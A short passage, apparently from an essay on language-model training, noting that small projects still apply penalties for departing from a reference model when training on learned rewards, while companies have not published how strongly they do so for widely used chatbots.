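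So at least some researchers still use penalties in the cases where, in theory, they matter most. But these are mostly small projects, and their developers want stable training and fluent text for their own sake. Companies do not seem to have published how strongly they penalise departures from a reference when they train the most widely used chatbots on learned rewards, or whether that has changed as competition has grown.
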